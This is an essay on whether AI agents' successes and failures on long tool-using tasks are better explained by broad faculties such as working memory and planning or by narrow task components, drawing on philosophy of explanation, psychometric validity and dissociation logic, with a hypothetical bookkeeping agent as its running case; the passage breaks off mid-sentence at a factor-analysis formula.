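# Explaining AI agents' task performance by general faculties or by task components

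## What does it mean to explain an agent's performance by its capacities?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading text, acting through software tools, seeing the result and acting again until it stops. The people who build and study agents usually explain an agent's success or failure on a long task by naming capacities, which are things the system can do under stated conditions. Broad capacities, such as "working memory" and "planning", are called general faculties. These terms come from psychology, and applying them to an agent assumes that it uses one ability in many different tasks. Narrow capacities are called task components. One example is "rereads a balance after a tool changes it", which matters in bookkeeping and a few similar jobs and can be measured with a purpose-built test. A decomposition explains performance on a whole task by several capacities and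 the way they combine. The choice between general faculties and task components determines what to test, what to expect of the agent on its next job and what to change when it fails.

### Once round the loop

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent combines a model with a harness, which is ordinary software that supplies the instructions, the tools, any stored notes and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. The harness first assembles a text that describes the job, lists the tools and how to ask for them, and includes the day's request. It passes this text to the model, which writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a request for a supplier's balance, the harness looks it up, because the model cannot access the ledger directly, and adds the figure to the end of the text. It then passes the whole text to the model again. The run ends when the model writes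 a closing message instead of a request, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps.

The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. In the simplest setup, only the text in the window carries information from one step to the next, because the model's parameters stay fixed during the run. A balance from step 5 can therefore affect step 22 only if it is still in the text. When a run outgrows the window, the harness has to cut or summarise earlier material, or save notes to a file that the agent can open later. In everyday talk, a failure of the agent's memory can mean either that the agent didn't use a balance that was in its text or that the harness had removed the balance.

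### Functional analysis

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gave an account of explanation by capacities that philosophers still debate. On this account, some dispositions can be explained by a general law alone. For example, a light object released under water rises because of Archimedes' principle, which applies to everything that displaces water. Other dispositions can be explained by what Cummins called the analytical strategy, which analyses a capacity of a system into several other capacities, of the system or its components, whose "programmed" exercise amounts to an exercise of the original one. "Programmed" here means that a flow chart could set out the organisation. An assembly line can make its product because each worker or machine can do one job and the jobs happen in a certain order. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to cook can bake a cake by following a recipe, as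 long as no single instruction takes special skill. In this case the simpler capacities belong to the cook as a whole, and we don't need to identify which parts of the cook are responsible for them.

An analysis of the bookkeeping agent following this pattern would list its steps: looking up an invoice, matching it to an order, posting a credit, reading a balance and issuing a payment. It would also give the order of the steps and the conditions on them, such as that the agent must reread a balance after any step that changes it and before paying. An agent could pass a test of each step and still pay the wrong amounts because it doesn't reread the balance.

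Many analyses of a capacity are true but explain little. Cummins's example is the noise of the circulatory system: each part makes its own sound, the sounds combine, and the heartbeat accounts for the throb. Here the capacities of the parts hardly differ from the capacity of the whole. On Cummins's view, an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain and different in kind from it, because more of the explanation then lies in how they are organised. The same test applies to claims about agents. Attributing an agent's success at long tasks to "long-horizon ability" only restates what needs explaining. "Good planning" explains only a little more until someone states what the planning consists of and what else has to happen for a plan to become a finished job.

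Cummins later added that explaining a performance by capacities requires evidence of those capacities apart from the analysis that invokes them. Weiskopf (2020), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, gives the example of a child doing division. If the explanation is that the child can copy numbers, multiply and add, one needs separate evidence that the child can do these things. For agents, getting such evidence depends largely on whether tests measure the capacities they are named after.

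Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that even a well-supported functional analysis is only a sketch of a mechanism, with some of the structure left out. The online note *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* summarises their view. Adding the missing structure turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation, which names the parts of the system, what each does and how they fit together. For an agent, that would mean saying which computations inside the network, and which lines of the harness, produce each step. The missing structure matters because a flow chart with no parts attached may describe only a possible way of doing the job, rather than the way the agent does it, and two agents can arrive at the same payments by different routes.

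Weiskopf replies that researchers can use evidence to tell the actual analysis of a capacity from a merely possible one without listing the system's parts. They can propose one breakdown of a capacity and then find by experiment that people exercise it in some other way. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, takes a middle position that suits agents well. Rumana argues that Piccinini and Craver are right about the full explanation of a single event, which must include everything that made a difference to it, but wrong about explanations of general types of behaviour, and probably about explanations of why one thing happened rather than another. Rumana discusses a 1969 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They answered equally fast whether it had or not. Sternberg explained the equal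 times without referring to neurons. He inferred that people checked every entry before answering, because stopping at a match would have made "yes" answers faster.

Most questions about a failed agent have this contrastive form, such as why it paid one amount and not another. Saying what the agent did or failed to do can be enough to answer them. Rumana also points out that functional analysis relies on the structure of the task in a way that mechanistic explanation does not, and argues that the two are distinct if a task can be specified independently of the mechanism that performs it. Task components can be specified this way. For example, we can tell from the job that the balance must be current at the moment of payment before we look at any agent.

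### From faculties to modules

The oldest way to choose which capacities to name is to list a few general ones. According to the entry on modularity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle began with nutrition, perception and mind, and from the Middle Ages a typical list included perception, memory, will, judgement, intellect or imagination. Faculty psychologists used the word "faculty" only for capacities they considered fundamental. None of them would have posited a separate faculty for playing chess, balancing a chequebook or booking a flight, because they explained such abilities by several faculties working together.

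Critics long complained that explanations by faculties were empty. The physician Galen held that people call a cause a "faculty" when they do not know what it really is, and later critics objected that a faculty of perception explains perceiving only by renaming it. The approach fell out of favour in the later nineteenth century because of this complaint and because phrenology, which claimed to find faculties in distinct regions of the brain, had been discredited. The same complaint applies equally to saying that an agent lost track of a balance because it has a poor memory.

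In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) revived the subject and distinguished horizontal from vertical faculties, a distinction directly relevant to agents. A horizontal faculty works across subject matters. If a person uses the same mechanism to identify wildflowers and to balance a chequebook, there is good reason to call it horizontal. A vertical faculty is specific to one subject matter. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, believed only in vertical faculties, so he considered a musician's memory for music to be part of musical aptitude and unrelated to memory for geometry. His main argument was that if memory were a single faculty, anyone good at remembering one sort of thing would be good at remembering every sort.

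Fodor thought the argument was fallacious because one faculty may do well in one task and badly in another, depending on the other faculties it works with. Top chess players remember the positions of pieces better than they remember other things, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in ways that make no sense. Their memory for positions depends on their understanding of the game, so no special chess memory is needed to explain it. Fodor's answer is right, but anyone who defends a general faculty this way has to state beforehand how each task combines faculties. Otherwise, no pattern of scores could ever count against the general faculty.

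Fodor's modules are a modern version of Gall's vertical faculties. They are fast, automatic mechanisms that each handle one kind of input and have little access to information elsewhere in the mind. Fodor placed them mainly in perception and left reasoning and decision-making to other systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes how evolutionary psychologists have since loosened the definition and argued for a far more modular mind than Fodor did. A task component need not be a module in either sense. "Rereads a changed balance" describes something the agent does, without implying that it has a dedicated mechanism for doing it. Researchers have recently drawn up lists of faculties for AI systems too, and whether test scores support those lists is a statistical question.

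### Working memory and planning

Two faculties often come up in discussions of agents, and the terms for both have stricter meanings in psychology. Working memory means holding a small amount of information in mind and updating it while using it. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch gave the idea its modern form in 1974. They asked people to judge simple statements while remembering a string of digits. Remembering six digits, close to the limit of what most people can repeat back, slowed their reasoning but did not severely impair it. If a single short-term store served both purposes, the digits should have left little room for reasoning. The model that grew out of this work has an attention controller with limited capacity and separate stores for speech sounds and for visual and spatial material.

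Working memory involves manipulating information as well as holding it. Repeating a telephone number with three added to each digit tests working memory, whereas repeating it unchanged tests only storage. State tracking is a narrower notion, which means giving the current value of something after a series of changes to it. A person doing this without pencil and paper relies on working memory. An agent can refer to its earlier text, much as a person could refer to written notes, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether the human term also applies to agents.

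Planning means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal, before or while acting. In 1979, Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth modelled how people plan a day's errands and distinguished planning from monitoring and guiding a plan to its conclusion. Execution means carrying out the chosen steps. An agent that draws up a correct payment schedule and then pays a wrong amount has failed in execution, and a test that scores only the schedule would not detect the error.

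### Newell's objection

Allen Newell doubted that studying capacities one at a time would ever explain how a person does anything. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), a symposium commentary often dated 1973, lists 59 phenomena that experimenters had found and 24 either-or questions they had tried to answer, such as whether processing is serial or parallel and whether memory is single or dual. Newell admired the experiments, but the questions were never settled. He expected another thirty years at the same rate to add perhaps a hundred phenomena and forty oppositions without producing the missing explanation.

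Newell based his diagnosis on what he called the control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. A list of a programming language's operations, such as arithmetic and assignment, is not enough to predict what a given program will do. Similarly, a list of someone's mental operations is not enough to determine how that person did the task, and a critic can always suggest another way. Newell therefore gave experimenters two rules, "Know the method your subject is using to perform the experimental task" and never average over methods. His classic case is a group of learners who each go from ignorance to mastery in a single trial, but at different times. Averaging their results produces a smooth curve of gradual learning that describes none of them.

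The rules apply to agents with little change. An agent may keep a running total in a notes file in one run, check the ledger before each payment in another, and rely on a figure from much earlier in the text in a third. A "memory score" averaged over all three runs doesn't describe the method the agent used in any of them.

Newell proposed three remedies. First, theorists could build complete models that perform the experimental task. Second, they could study all of a single complex task, such as chess, and fit every small experiment into that study. Donald Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication came close to this. It modelled how people work out problems like 17 × 638 in their heads, and took the time for each operation from separate small studies instead of tuning the model to the final results. Third, theorists could build one system that performs many different small tasks, such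 as a whole intelligence test.

Newell's call to do all of one task supports narrow, task-by-task analysis, and people tend to cite him for that side. But his call for a single system that performs many tasks requires a theory of the fixed machinery every task shares, which is close to what general faculties were meant to supply. His complaint therefore applies to any list of capacities, broad or narrow, that lacks an account of what selects among them. For AI agents, part of that account is unusually easy to get, because the harness is code and can log every tool call. The model's choice of which tool to call next remains hard to explain.

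### A wrong payment at step 22

A hypothetical case shows how the two kinds of explanation differ. A bookkeeping agent is doing a job that takes 30 tool calls. At step 5 it looks up what the company owes a certain supplier, and the ledger returns $4,200. At step 14 it posts a $600 credit note from the same supplier, and the tool returns only a confirmation that the posting succeeded. The agent works on other suppliers in the steps between. At step 22 it pays the supplier $4,200 instead of the correct $3,600.

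One explanation is that the agent's working memory failed. The agent had to remember a figure, update it when the credit arrived, and use the result eight steps later while keeping track of many other figures, and this exceeded its capacity. The other explanation is that the agent does not reread a balance after something has changed it, and treats the last figure it looked up as current. Both explanations fit the wrong payment, so they have to be judged by what they predict in other cases.

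| Change or observation | If working memory failed | If the agent does not reread |
|---|---|---|
| More suppliers between the credit note and the payment | More errors per credit note | The same rate of error per credit note |
| A three-step job: look up, post credit, pay | Few errors | Errors as common as before |
| The wrong amounts themselves | A mixture: old balances, other suppliers' balances, slips in subtraction | Almost always the old balance |
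| The credit tool's reply includes the new balance | Some errors remain in crowded runs | Most errors disappear |
| Following chess pieces through a list of moves | Errors grow with the number of changes to follow | No prediction |

The phrase "per credit note" in the table matters because longer jobs can fail more often even if the error rate per credit note stays the same. Suppose the agent has a one-in-twenty chance of skipping the reread after each balance change, regardless of what else is happening, and each skip leads to a wrong payment. A job with two such changes then goes wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and a job with twenty goes wrong about 64 per cent of the time. A chart of failures against length would look as if a memory store were filling up, although the longer job only had more chances for the same error. Failure that rises with length is the evidence people most often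 give for a memory limit, but on its own it does not distinguish a memory limit from a constant error rate per change.

A successful repair may not distinguish the two explanations either. If the harness forces a fresh lookup immediately before every payment, the errors should stop under either explanation, because the lookup supplies the missing reread and the agent no longer has to hold and update the information itself. Both explanations could also be wrong. If the harness had cut step 14 from the text to save room, the model had no sign at step 22 that a credit note existed. Reading the exact text that the model received would show whether this happened.

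### Describing, predicting, repairing

A decomposition can be used to describe failures, predict new ones or repair an agent, and one that works for one purpose may not work for another. Description is the least demanding use. A team that sorts 500 failed runs into "memory", "planning" and "tool use" for a quarterly report needs little more than categories that two readers would apply in the same way.

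Capacities are predictive if measuring them lets us forecast performance on jobs nobody has tried yet. They can do that without revealing how the system works. Weiskopf cites Craver's example of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which relate voltage to conductance in a nerve cell's membrane. The equations are useful for prediction, but Craver holds that they explain nothing by themselves. A reader who commented on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* separated prediction from explanation less sharply, citing Newell and Herbert Simon's analysis of how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The commenter estimated that it predicted people's behaviour with about 90 per cent accuracy, which would be surprising if the analysis explained nothing. But the commenter granted that an analysis of a task explains only the subtasks, their order and the result.

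Repair requires knowing what would happen if one changed something, and having the means to change it. An explanation does not always provide those means. Weiskopf notes that astronomers can explain why a disc of gas around a black hole behaves like a viscous fluid, though nobody can adjust the disc. Conversely, an engineer may fix the wrong payments with a forced lookup without having a settled view of why they occurred. In the invoice case, the working-memory explanation gives some reason to expect trouble if the company moves the agent to stock-keeping in a warehouse, but the engineer can learn little from it about a repair beyond "lighten the load". The engineer can turn the rereading explanation into a one-line rule in the harness, but it gives no reason to expect trouble in the warehouse unless stock levels there also change after the agent has looked them up.

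## What would show that a decomposition is right?

Psychologists had to use test scores to infer capacities that nobody can observe long before anyone built an AI agent. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an account of such inferences that researchers on language models still cite. It uses "construct" to mean an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect test scores to reflect, such as proneness to anxiety. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is named for.

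Some tests don't need construct validation, which Cronbach and Meehl reserved for qualities that no outcome or list of items fully defines. An employer may not care what a test with wooden blocks measures, as long as the scores predict who will do the job well. In other cases, the tester can define the whole range of relevant items and sample from it. This makes claims about task components easier to check than claims about general faculties. To test whether an agent rereads a balance after a tool changes it, an engineer can define the relevant jobs, sample from them and look in the log for the second lookup. Nobody can list the situations that make up "working memory", so anyone who claims that a test measures it has to argue indirectly.

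The indirect argument relies on what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a set of laws connecting the construct to other constructs and to observable things. In their invented example, test scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains the whole pattern better than ambition does. Successful predictions about very different behaviours are stronger evidence than repeated predictions about similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.

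A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may not measure the construct, the theory about the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. A defender of general faculties can therefore always blame the test. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to revise the theory after a failure, but required them to check the revision on new data. They also held that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A recall test might support conclusions about how an agent answers questions on a long document but not about how it keeps a ledger.

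### Two capacities, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this reasoning into a procedure. They argue that every test combines the trait it is meant to measure with a method that could also be used for other traits, and that both affect the score. Evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant when tests of supposedly different traits do not agree closely. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher needs at least two of each.

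Suppose a laboratory tests 40 agents on state tracking and planning. Each capacity has two tests, a multiple-choice quiz and a job with tools in a simulated office. The table below gives invented correlations between the scores, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no such relation. The figures in brackets show how each test correlates with a repeat of itself.

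| | State tracking, quiz | Planning, quiz | State tracking, tools | Planning, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, quiz | (.90) | | | |
| Planning, quiz | .78 | (.88) | | |
| State tracking, tools | .22 | .19 | (.85) | |
| Planning, tools | .21 | .20 | .74 | (.86) |

In the full table, an agent's state-tracking score on the quiz is a weak predictor of its state tracking with tools (.22), only slightly better than its planning score on the quiz (.19). This is evidence against a single broad ability behind state tracking and planning, which someone who had given only the quizzes might infer from the .78 correlation between the two quiz scores.

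A simple model estimates how much of the difference in scores is due to the method. Suppose the differences between agents on each test come from independent sources: a share *g* common to all four tests, a share *c* due to the capacity, a share *m* due to the method, and a remainder specific to that test. Two tests that share neither capacity nor method then correlate at *g*, two tests of the same capacity by different methods at *g* + *c*, and two tests of different capacities by the same method at *g* + *m*. In the table, these correlations average .20, .21 and .76, so *g* is .20, *c* is .01 and *m* is .56. The method accounts for more than half of the differences between agents, and the capacity each test is named for accounts for about 1%.

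Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods should be clearly above zero. Second, they should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should preferably also be higher than those between tests of different traits by the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. The invented scores fail the first requirement, because samples of 40 often produce correlations of .2 by chance, and they fail the third by a wide margin. Testing the fourth requires at least three capacities, because two have only one relation between them.

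Real data can look just as bad. Campbell and Fiske reprinted figures from a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated between .10 and .16.

A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. Three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated only .23 to .31 with one another. Each correlated at least as strongly with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. Similarly, the data would not support a separate planning faculty if planning tests correlated more strongly with general reasoning tests than with one another.

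The choice of systems affects all these figures. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink when the people in a sample differ little on a trait, as might happen in a comparison of a few leading agents. Mixing very small and very large models raises the correlations, and *g* with them, because larger models tend to do better at everything. The line between trait and method also depends on the tester's purpose. Skill at producing a required output format is a nuisance in a memory test, but it is what the tester needs to measure if the agent's job is to fill in forms. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, written for the framework's 65th anniversary, notes that researchers who use later statistical versions of the framework still struggle to separate traits from methods and do not agree on the best statistical model.

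### The evidence behind current benchmarks

Developers of benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) often give little evidence that their tests measure the named capacity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 and used a keyword search to reduce these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

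About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute. About 61 per cent treated their subject as a composite of several abilities. For example, one benchmark of "agentic capabilities" required sub-abilities such as recognising the user's intent and producing structured output. A single score on such a benchmark cannot show which sub-ability failed, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each one separately.

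Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 per cent compared their results with those from other benchmarks of similar abilities, the obvious first step towards convergent evidence. Sixteen per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages involve some judgement. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate, at .52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is complete agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ends before most of the 2025 and 2026 work on agents. Still, the percentages are a reason to ask for evidence that a benchmark called "planning" measures planning before using its scores to explain anything.

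### Failing a test for another reason

Developmental psychologists have long known that a child may fail a test despite having the ability it is supposed to measure. The child may not understand the question, or may be unable to hold back a first response. These extra challenges are called auxiliary task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones.

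They compared ways of testing for the same knowledge. For two kinds of reasoning, the more demanding test required the model to write the answer, while the less demanding one compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of answers. One item says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, then asks for the price of the coat. The model had to write $1.50 to pass the first test, but only had to give $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer, $3, to pass the second. For word prediction and grammar, the more demanding test asked the model a question about a piece of text, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, while the less demanding one measured the probabilities the model gave to the text itself.

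Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all now superseded and none trained to follow instructions. Models generally did better when the demands were lower, and this gap tended to be wider for smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick questions like the one about the coat. In the Pythia family of models, the gap changed little with size on several of the tasks. Hu and Frank also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training and found that its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

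Suppose a small model fails a planning test that requires a strictly formatted list of actions, and a large model passes. The difference might lie in planning, in formatting or in both. A researcher can separate the two by testing formatting alone, for instance by giving each model a finished plan and asking it to write the plan in the required format. Bean and colleagues recommend such baselines. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 21.1 per cent required structured formats at least some of the time.

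An engineer who wants to predict an agent's work has a different aim from a psychologist looking for hidden knowledge. A bookkeeping agent has to write a valid tool call to pay a supplier, so knowledge that appears only in the model's probabilities is not enough. The more demanding test, which requires the model to produce the answer, may therefore be better for predicting end-to-end success. To explain failures, the engineer also needs the test that measures probabilities, because the gap between the two results separates missing knowledge from trouble in using it.

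Systems can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Voudouris describes how researchers gave language models a story in which someone reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn without looking inside. Several models correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate, which suggested that they could reason about beliefs. When researchers made the bag transparent, models still answered chocolate, although the person could now see the popcorn.

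Changing a test's instructions, output limit or scoring rule (its response protocol) helps catch both kinds of error. If a "memory" score collapses under a lower output limit, the score depended partly on room to write intermediate results. That counts against the test if the theory is that the model tracks a balance internally, but not if the theory is that it writes down each change. Cronbach and Meehl likewise argued that high stability in people's scores may support or undermine an interpretation, depending on what the theory predicts. A score that never changes may also reflect only memorised answers.

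### Dissociations

Neuropsychologists study capacities through brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage harms performance on one task and spares another. Cronbach and Meehl cite patients who did worse on a maze test after brain operations but no worse on conventional verbal tests. Porteus, who invented the maze test, argued that it was therefore the better measure of "planfulness". But damage may harm performance on one task more than on another only because that task is harder, just as a tired person may fail at long division and still manage addition.

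A double dissociation answers that objection. One patient does badly on task A and well on task B, and another patient shows the reverse. If both tasks depended only on a single capacity, the patient who did better on one could not do worse on the other, except by chance. So at least two things must differ between the patients. Many researchers have gone further and inferred that the tasks use separate systems.

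The inference from a double dissociation to separate components fails in simple cases. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite problem. Both foods go through the same digestive system, apart from small chemical differences. A double dissociation can also occur when neither task has any parts of its own. Javelin throwing and shot-putting both use the whole hand, but they put pressure on different places, so an athlete in each event may get blisters that spoil that event but not the other.

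Chater's third example carries over most directly to agents. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the right hand and the legs. Someone with an injured right hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The dissociation comes from the backup available for each task. Suppose a harness deletes old text during a long run. An agent that has lost a balance can look it up again in the ledger, but if it has lost an instruction the user gave at the start, it may have nowhere to find it. The agent could then succeed at the job that needs the balance and fail at the one that needs the instruction, even if it had used its earlier text in the same way for both.

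A more detailed case comes from an artificial neural network that Plaut trained in 1995 to get from the spelling of words to their meanings. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and less on its feed-forward connections, which carry activity onwards. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired performance on concrete words, even though the network had no separate module for either kind.

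Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-mechanism network in which apparent double dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve of performance. The risk is high for language models because researchers can compare so many of them. If 40 models each had a true accuracy of 70 per cent on two tests of 50 questions, the most lopsided model in each direction would typically score about 20 percentage points higher on one test than on the other through luck alone. A researcher who reported only those two models would have a striking double dissociation, but it would probably disappear if the models were retested with new questions.

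Lesions can miss real modules too. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules. Dissociations can still constrain particular theories. Chater points out that even a single dissociation is powerful evidence against a class of theories if none of them can reproduce it.

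### Lesions in a machine with known parts

A microprocessor allows a cleaner test of the method, because engineers already know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience techniques to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

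In Jonas and Kording's study, removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a researcher might conclude that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. A game fails when it needs the missing operation, and the result is unlikely to generalize to other games.

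The lesions showed only whether a given game could start without a given transistor, and they showed that correctly. The mistake would be to name a part after the task that failed without it. If deleting a line from an agent's harness breaks only supplier payments, that does not show that the line is the payment component. The line might format dates, and the payment tool might be the only one that rejects a badly formatted date.

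Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions could have revealed more if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Neuroscientists can rarely find behaviour that uses only one process, but engineers can more easily build a task that isolates one in an agent, for example by having it only change a balance and then answer a question about it. Even then, knowing where a function is located falls well short of what Jonas and Kording mean by understanding. The useful description of the chip includes registers that store values, a unit that does arithmetic and a cycle that fetches and carries out instructions. A list of which transistors stop which games when lesioned contains none of this organisation.

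### Changing one component and predicting the result

A good decomposition should predict whether a change will help and by how much. The bookkeeping agent skips one reread in twenty and pays a wrong amount each time, so about 40 per cent of jobs with ten balance changes will contain such an error. Suppose an engineer adds a line to the tool's reply saying that the balance has changed, and in a separate test the agent then skips only one reread in forty. If the rereading explanation is right, and the lapses are independent of one another, the share of jobs with an error should fall to about 22 per cent. A fall to only 38 per cent would suggest that most wrong payments had another cause, while a fall to 5 per cent would suggest that the new line did something besides prompt a reread.

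Interventions give misleading results when they change more than their target. The extra line, for example, also makes the text longer and draws attention to the supplier at a useful moment. The engineer can check for this by making a sham change, such as adding a line of the same length about the supplier's address, and by confirming that scores for other components don't change. Replacing a component with one that never fails is a stronger version of the same experiment, but the replacement may also supply information that the agent used to get elsewhere.

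Tasks that weren't used to build the decomposition provide a further check, because a researcher can nearly always find some set of capacities that fits existing scores. The main danger is that a decomposition can pass this check too easily. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, analysed scores from a public leaderboard of language models. One existing approach, factor analysis, infers hidden abilities from how scores rise and fall together, and its leading factor appeared to mostly reflect model size. Such a factor can predict performance on new tests quite well, since larger models usually do better, but it doesn't support any particular list of faculties.

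Kearns proposed a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its capabilities, and those capabilities influence its test scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model removed the dominant size-like factor and predicted held-out tests more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model scale. Any claim that a profile of capacities predicts new tasks should be tested similarly, and the profile should at least predict better than model size or average score does.

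Training can make this check unreliable. In Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching for mental tests, a higher score reflects a real gain if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. When a developer trains a model on problems resembling a benchmark, it is similarly unclear whether a higher score reflects a real gain, and new questions in the same style will not settle this. The researcher needs tasks that require the same capacity but look different, such as stock records in place of supplier balances.

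### Tests for the evidence on agents

Evidence for a general faculty or a task component is stronger the more of these tests it passes:

- Different methods of measuring the capacity agree with one another more than they agree with measures of other capacities.
- Systems that fail the test can meet its other demands, such as the answer format, when researchers test those demands alone.
- The result survives changes to the instructions, output limit or scoring rule, except where the theory predicts a change.
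- A dissociation reappears on new questions, and differences in difficulty or available backups do not explain it.
- Changing one component alters success on the whole task by roughly the predicted amount, and a sham change does not.
- The decomposition predicts results on unfamiliar tasks better than model size or average score does.

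## Do the faculties named in human psychology group AI test scores?

These tests require a list of general faculties. The two most serious lists come from attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the breadth of human cognitive ability.

### Two lists of ten

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) named ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

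They trust the list mainly because it draws on several kinds of evidence about people, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. They also expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The list describes what a system achieves and leaves open how it does so. For example, it does not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not have. An agent could earn the same memory score whether it reads a balance from its notes file or finds it in its context window.

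The DeepMind group proposes measuring the faculties by giving the same unpublished tasks, in several formats, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's profile would show what percentage of those adults it outperforms on each faculty. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues took the 16 broad abilities in a standard version of the theory, left out six physical or sensory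 ones, and defined their ten components from the rest. Three of the components are working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. The other seven are mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, speed, visual processing and auditory processing.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose this theory because humans are the only example of general intelligence and because they consider it the best-supported account of human abilities. They also wanted tests of narrow abilities, since a system can sometimes complete a broad task by compensating for a weakness. Each component counts for 10 per cent of the overall score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, though both models have since been superseded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory also has the advantage of a structure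 psychologists fixed beforehand, so nobody can quietly narrow it after seeing which parts a system does well on. Researchers could still adjust the choice of tests and weights in that way.

The lists differ on where they put planning and working memory, the two faculties people most often mention when an agent fails. DeepMind puts planning among the executive functions, next to inhibition, while Hendrycks and colleagues put it under reasoning, next to deduction. Hendrycks and colleagues make working memory a component of its own, but in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues put "working memory update" under metacognition. They took their five capabilities and 16 finer operations from ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. They call their components orthogonal, but they tested only four models, far too few to show whether the scores vary independently.

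These disagreements are testable. If planning is a kind of reasoning, scores on planning tests should correlate more strongly with scores on deduction tests than with scores on inhibition tests.

### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis is the usual method for checking such predictions. A researcher gives several tests to many systems, works out the correlation between each pair of tests, and looks for a few unobserved quantities, called latent factors, that would reproduce those correlations. With a single factor, the model for system *i* on test *j* is

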